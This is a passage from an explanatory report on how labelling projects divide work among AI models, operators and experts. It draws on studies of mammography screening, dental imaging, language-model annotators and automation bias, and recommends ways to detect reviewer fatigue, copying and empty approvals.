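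*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how routers tend to favour the expert that is the best choice most often, and proposes a training method that compensates for this. All the experts in the study were models, though, not people.

Collecting the training data can also be expensive. The standard approach requires every expert to answer every training case. Having three experts answer 10,000 cases at $8 an answer would cost $240,000, compared with $5,250 in fees for routing one batch of parts.

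For each case, DeSalvo and colleagues' method picks one expert at random, then sets the chance of asking that expert. The chance is higher when the routers still under consideration differ more in how they rate the expert on that case. Training gives more weight to answers that had a low chance of being collected, so that the selection doesn't bias the result. On ten public datasets, this method was about as accurate as the standard one with fewer than 40% of the answers.

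Much of that saving comes simply from limiting how many experts are asked. Asking at most one of two experts at least halves the number of answers, and asking at most one of 26, as on one of the datasets, cuts it by at least 96%. Accuracy hardly suffered, which is more interesting, but the experts were simulated. Each was always right about one category and guessed at random on the others, whereas real reviewers' strengths are rarely so clear-cut. The method also assumes that the right label is already known for every training case.

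A factory with one kind of operator and one kind of expert may not need a trained router. Two thresholds are easier to check and explain, and a router has to perform noticeably better than the thresholds to justify collecting its training data.

### One or two radiologists in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial tested routing on more than 100,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Half the women had the standard screening, in which two breast radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

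*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction in reading that the trial measured.

The trial's final results came out in January 2026. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the closest thing to a count of missed cancers, although some will have grown after the scan. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

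| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The method passed, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial shows that single reading of low-risk scans didn't make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't show that it made them rarer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" (82 compared with 93), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

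The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but overdiagnosis could account for some of it. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at or between screenings. If the AI group's extra cancers included some that would never have caused harm, they would raise this share without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

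MASAI varied how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one read every scan, including those with the lowest scores. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a radiographer or a trained operator could read the easy ones. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images, which may have helped one radiologist perform as well as two.

A Spanish study went further and left the low-risk scans to the model alone. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists no longer had to read about two-thirds of the scans. The abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), reports that radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, and the study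 could not show that this increase was within its acceptable limit.

The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many cancers were in the scans that nobody read. Any cancers missed there would be confident errors, like the 10 cracks in the factory's automatic tier, and would be found only as interval cancers or at a later screening. A programme that accepts scans automatically therefore needs the kind of follow-up that MASAI had.

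### A language model as the first reviewer

For text, the first reviewer can be a language model that labels every item. Experts then check the items on which it is least confident and a random sample of the rest. Whether this works depends on how often the model labels specialist material correctly and whether its confidence is low when it is wrong.

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the experts' guidelines and tested them on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled by consensus. When simply asked for a label, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most accurate of the four models not built for longer reasoning, averaging 68.7%. Its accuracy was 86.5% on one set of legal texts and 47% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made them slightly less accurate, and the two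 models built for longer reasoning did only marginally better in most comparisons.

The researchers also had three models discuss the items they disagreed on. This improved accuracy, and by the end the models agreed almost perfectly, but they were still wrong about many items. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first answer, even when it was wrong and another model was right. A project that uses disagreement between models as a sign of difficulty should record it before any discussion, because little disagreement remains afterwards.

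These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, describe a system that extracts facts from clinical trial plans, such as who may take part and what happens at each visit. Its average score rose from 69.6% to 87.8% when they moved to newer models and improved the prompts and the search for relevant passages. Even those newer models date from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026, so the older accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a project could expect now.

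Babaeipour and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5, as first reviewer to create the reference answers for these scores. For each item, GPT-5 received the full trial plan and three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other models, with their sources hidden. It chose one or wrote its own, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Experts then reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 random items from the rest. They confirmed GPT-5's answers for 35 of the 40 and all 24 random ones.

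That pattern is encouraging, but the samples are very small. The experts found no errors in the 24 confident answers, but the true error rate among such answers could still be as high as 12%, about the same as the rate they found among the least confident. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all five errors would fall among the 40 low-rated items about 9% of the time. The experts were also judging existing answers, which people tend to accept too easily.

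The researchers estimate that their reference answers are about as accurate as those of two people labelling independently, but they didn't compare the two methods, and they work for the company that built the system. Their design is sound, though, particularly in drawing the random sample only from items that experts would otherwise not have seen. That sample is the only part of the scheme that can reveal confident errors, so it needs to be much larger than 24 items. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% would take about 300 error-free items for each kind of question.

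## When the expert's check is not good enough

Most of the arrangements described so far end with an expert, whose answer nobody checks. But an expert working honestly can still approve a wrong label because the job is too long, the image doesn't show the problem, or a model's answer is persuasive. Some reviewers also approve labels without examining them. Both kinds of approval look like sound ones in the records unless the project has planned a way to detect them.

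### Too many hard claims

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked experts to check whether the scientific literature supported claims in long research reports written by AI systems. The experts were PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Each proposed six questions from their own specialty, then chose the three of the six resulting reports they felt most confident about checking.

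Nearly a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers made 120 of these false by inserting errors of the kind AI reports contain, such as a misattributed citation, and confirmed that the other 23 were true. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so at least 33 of the 56 errors were false claims that an expert had accepted. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84% on the hidden ones but been wrong about most of the others.

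Lack of time is a likely cause. A single hard claim can take hours to check, but the whole project used a little over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. Huang and colleagues didn't compare different time limits, so nobody knows how much better the experts would have done with more time. In a pilot, the researchers also saw reviewers' attention fade after the first several claims. Reviewers were slower and less accurate when the work was even slightly outside their specialty.

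The revised procedure gave the experts something to argue with. An AI agent, a program that searches for papers and reads them, checked the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the label on file, it had to supply evidence, and the expert then kept or changed the label. The experts did this three times, with a stronger agent each time:

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
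|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First agent | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second agent | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third agent | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

In the first of these audits, the agent was right about 40 hidden claims that the experts had got wrong, and the experts adopted its answer on 32 of them. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the experts had got right, and it persuaded them to abandon their correct answer on 4. The agent and the experts were both wrong on 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of these.

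The gain is large, but no group of experts rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of it may come from seeing the claims a second time. The lesson for a labelling project is to give experts fewer cases and show them the evidence. If a project records the order and time of each answer, it can detect fatigue as a rise in errors on hidden cases late in a session.

### Experts who agree on the wrong answer

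More time doesn't help if the image doesn't show the problem. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, usually from an infection inside the tooth. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for it, and recorded where each study's labels came from:

| Source of the reference standard | Studies |
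|---|---|
| Experts reading the same image as the model | 33 |
| Impossible to determine | 1 |
| The same image combined with other information | 2 |
| Independent evidence of current disease | 6 |
| Result of treatment years later | 2 |

A dental X-ray misses most of this disease. In jaws from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan called cone-beam CT revealed 89%. Several experts can therefore look at the same X-ray, agree that a tooth is healthy, and all be wrong. (Often they don't agree either. Two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays disagreed about 22% of the teeth.)

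One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when checked against two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when checked against cone-beam CT. The first test used only 20 X-rays, and the two tests involved different patients, so the change of reference may not explain the whole gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also work out what a high score would mean for a model that had learned only to copy its human readers. If *s* and *c* are its sensitivity and specificity against their labels, and *h* is the share of real disease that the readers find, then

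$$\text{true sensitivity} = s\,h + (1-c)(1-h)$$

With *s* = 0.90, *c* = 0.98 and *h* = 0.27, the true sensitivity is about 0.26. A real model may do better by picking up traces that people overlook, or slightly worse by missing exactly what they miss. A study that uses the same image for the model and the people can't show which. The review wasn't systematic, so its counts describe only these 44 studies, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact proportion.

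Neither high agreement between reviewers nor the figures on clinician variability that the FDA requests in its draft will reveal this failure. To detect it, the project has to record where each label came from and whether the reviewers had any evidence that the model lacked.

### When to replace opinion with other evidence

A larger panel is the cheapest thing to try, and it works for some findings. For Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect:

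| Finding | Two individuals | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, any one reader is enough | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule (a small lump) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Readers who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so only one reader needed to spot it. Panels still disagreed about nodules however they combined their answers, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that such findings may need another kind of image.

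A second imaging method should replace expert opinion when the problem is real but the first image can't show it reliably. The second image must contain information that the model didn't have, and its readers shouldn't know what the model or the first readers concluded. In the dental review, 11 models analyzed three-dimensional scans. None of the studies of those models had a fully independent reference, because the labels came wholly or partly from the same scans.

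A biopsy is necessary when different diseases look the same on any image. Some dark patches at the tip of a root are cysts or tumours unrelated to tooth infection. They made up 5.6% of the lesions in one series and 42.4% in another, which consisted of surgical biopsies. The second figure is probably high because surgeons operate on unusual cases, and a project that takes its test labels only from biopsies will favour unusual cases in the same way.

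Later patient outcomes are a suitable check for labels about the future and for diseases that become apparent with time, such as interval cancers in breast screening. They are weaker evidence of what was present when the image was taken, because the patient may since have been treated or developed new disease. The two dental studies that used outcomes followed patients for three and nine years, so their labels record how treatment turned out, not whether the original X-ray showed disease.

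A project needn't verify every case. Suppose experts label 200 teeth as diseased and 800 as healthy, and the project obtains scans for all 200 and for a random 80 of the 800. The scans show disease in 180 of the 200 and in 20 of the 80. Those 20 represent about 200 diseased teeth among the 800, so the experts found about 180 of 380 diseased teeth, or 47%. Without scaling up the 20, they would seem to have found 180 of 200, or 90%.

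Expert opinion is still a fair reference if the label is only meant to record what an expert would see in the image, or if a mistake would do little harm.

### Leaning on the machine

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on display. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the assessments, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals might have happened anyway, since people don't repeat their own estimates exactly.

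The effect can be much stronger. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time. The test was unusually hard, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

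Showing reviewers where the model found a problem might make its mistakes easier to catch. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this with the same experiment in a factory and in radiology. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 workers each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects within 35 minutes. In the United States, 113 radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All of them saw a score from a model. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that contributed to the score.

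| | Factory: score only | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology. Both gains are statistically significant. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone, which reached 95.6%.

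In the last row, radiologists with heatmaps let through about half of the model's mistakes, slightly more than those without. Anyone can check at a glance whether a component is missing from the highlighted part of a circuit board, but a highlighted shadow on a lung still needs interpretation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more when its answer is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

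That row is also the least certain. By the published rates, each model was wrong about only five images, so the figures depend heavily on which five. Because everyone worked with AI, the experiments compare two ways of presenting advice and don't measure automation bias.

Warnings take almost no effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that in experiments with fictitious tissue samples, they can reduce the influence of a model's mistakes. But they are unlikely to be enough, because Senoner and colleagues had already told all the radiologists that the model could be wrong.

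### Recording a judgement first

A stronger remedy is to hide the prediction until the reviewer records an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the model's answers from the start. The other group recorded provisional answers before seeing the model's, and could then revise their own.

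Surprisingly, the second group agreed with the model less often and took no longer over the task. But their agreement was lower whether the model was right or wrong, and they rarely revised an answer. The model was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of the advice they ignored was good. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, and they rated the model as less useful.

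The main drawback of having reviewers record a label before seeing the model's is therefore that they lose the model's help. A project can recover some of that help by automatically sending every disagreement to another reviewer, so that the first one doesn't have to admit a mistake. The loss is small if the reviewer is much better than the model, but if the model is much better, hiding its answer may do more harm than automation bias would.

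Recording first also creates evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for examining lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. For measurements, the same three numbers show how far the reviewer moved towards the model:

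$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{model} - \text{first}}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight near 1 in case after case means the reviewer is copying the model.

Reviewers should record their confidence as well as their labels. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. When they changed their confidence but not their label, they said it was mainly because they trusted the AI over their first judgement. A record of labels alone would miss these changes.

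If it is too expensive to have reviewers record their own judgement of every case before they see the model's label, a project can do this for a random tenth of cases and still measure how much its reviewers rely on the model.

### Problems in Google's labelling teams

Many failures have more ordinary causes. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people from Google Health teams in four medical fields about times when they had doubted a reviewer's labels. These are colleagues' recollections at one company, not measurements, but they are unusually frank.

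The most common problem was that experts didn't apply the instructions as intended. One pathology team found after labelling that half the reviewers had read a question one way and half the other, which made at least half the data useless. The team now tests its guidelines before a large job. In the glaucoma project, the best labeller was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. A clinician on the team thought specialists tended to trust their instincts and disregard the guidelines. Teams therefore tested experts on the guidelines, showed them the right answers with explanations, and had them retake the tests until they scored 100%.

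Clinical habits also made labels incomplete or inconsistent. Some doctors labelled only the most serious disease in an image because they would treat it first in a clinic. Doctors differed in how much evidence they wanted before calling a case positive. One who screens healthy people may accept fainter signs than one who treats advanced disease. The wording of a question can shift this threshold too. Asking whether a disease can be ruled out invites more positive labels than asking how confident the reviewer is that it may be present.

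The labelling form can also cause problems. Reviewers struggled with a form that allowed only "present" or "absent", so the team added intermediate answers. Huang and colleagues built a tool that lets experts jump from a claim to its place in the report and save their progress, partly to reduce errors from fatigue.

One Google team mixed cases with known answers into the ordinary work and found a reviewer who was much faster than everyone else and called nearly every image healthy. Because most images were healthy, this reviewer's overall accuracy was not dramatically lower than the others', but their sensitivity was almost zero. The team removed the reviewer and all their labels. Senoner and colleagues similarly excluded two of the 56 participating workers from their factory experiment for approving every product.

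| Cause | What the records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with two readings | Reviewers split into two groups, each consistent | Rewrite the instructions and relabel the affected cases |
| Expert ignores the instructions | Errors on cases that the instructions settle | A test on the instructions before work starts |
| Different thresholds | One expert flags far more of the same cases than another | A written cut-off with borderline examples |
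| Unsuitable form or tool | Many comments, skipped cases or reversed answers | More answer options, a better viewer |
| Fatigue | More errors late in a session | Shorter sessions, fewer cases |
| Empty approval | Short, uniform times and very few problems found | Hidden cases, then removal of the reviewer's labels |

An expert's threshold can also drift over time. If an expert flags 30% of a set of hidden cases in January and 45% of an equivalent set in June, their threshold has changed.

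### A monitoring routine

Three of the four Google teams didn't use hidden cases during the main labelling, mostly because cases with known answers were difficult and expensive to obtain. They may have had reviewers like the fast one without noticing. A project that acts on its labels should do at least the following:

1. Mix hidden cases with known answers into every reviewer's work, and attach a wrong prediction to some of them.
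2. Have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of accepted labels without seeing the first answer.
3. Record how often each reviewer overrides the model.
4. Compare the results by type of case at fixed intervals, and change the reviewer, the instructions or the evidence if they call for it.

Hidden cases need to include enough real problems. Suppose each reviewer in the invented metal factory gets five hidden cracked parts a week. After 12 weeks, a reviewer who misses 5% of cracks will miss about 3 of the 60, and one who misses 15% will miss about 9. If the company investigates anyone with seven or more misses, it will investigate the weaker reviewer about 80% of the time and the better one only about 3% of the time. Testing for a rare kind of crack takes longer or requires pooling results from several reviewers.

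Rechecking accepted labels reveals problems that nobody thought to plant. But it can't replace the hidden cases when real problems are rare, because finding no problems in a random sample of n labels only shows, with about 95% confidence, that the problem rate is below roughly 3/n (the rule of three).

Override rates are easy to collect but can mislead. The rates that Senoner and colleagues report imply that factory workers who saw only a score overrode about 8.5% of the model's predictions, while workers who saw heatmaps overrode about 4%. The workers with heatmaps were more accurate, because most of the other group's overrides rejected correct predictions. But a low rate can mean either that the model is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Including some predictions known to be wrong, without telling the reviewer, distinguishes the two, because an inattentive reviewer will accept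 those as well. A sudden change in the rate across all reviewers is more likely to come from the model or the data than from the reviewers.

Some results should change the level of reviewer, while others call for a different remedy:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Operators miss serious hidden cases that experts find | Retrain and retest the operators, and send these cases to experts meanwhile |
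| Operators and experts miss the same cases | Better images or a different test, not a higher level |
| Experts agree, but a biopsy or later outcome contradicts them | Replace expert opinion as the reference for that label |
| Experts do well early in a session and badly later | Keep the level and reduce the workload |
| Operators match experts on every important type of case | Move the work to operators and keep checking samples |

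Projects easily overlook the last row because using experts unnecessarily causes no visible problems. In *Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations*, by Cocos, Masino and colleagues, online workers labelled sentences from radiology reports, and a model trained on their labels did as well as one trained on experts' labels. But non-specialists did badly at labelling brain MRI reports in London, so a project can't assume that its own reports will be easy for non-specialists to label.

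When a second review is wasteful in this way, the reviewer changes almost nothing. If an expert checks 10,000 labels from operators at $8 each and corrects 20 of them, each correction costs $4,000. That is well worth paying for a weld in a reactor, but not for a scratch on a phone. However, an expert who approves labels without looking will also change almost nothing. Before moving the work to operators, the project should have both groups label the same hidden cases without seeing each other's answers.
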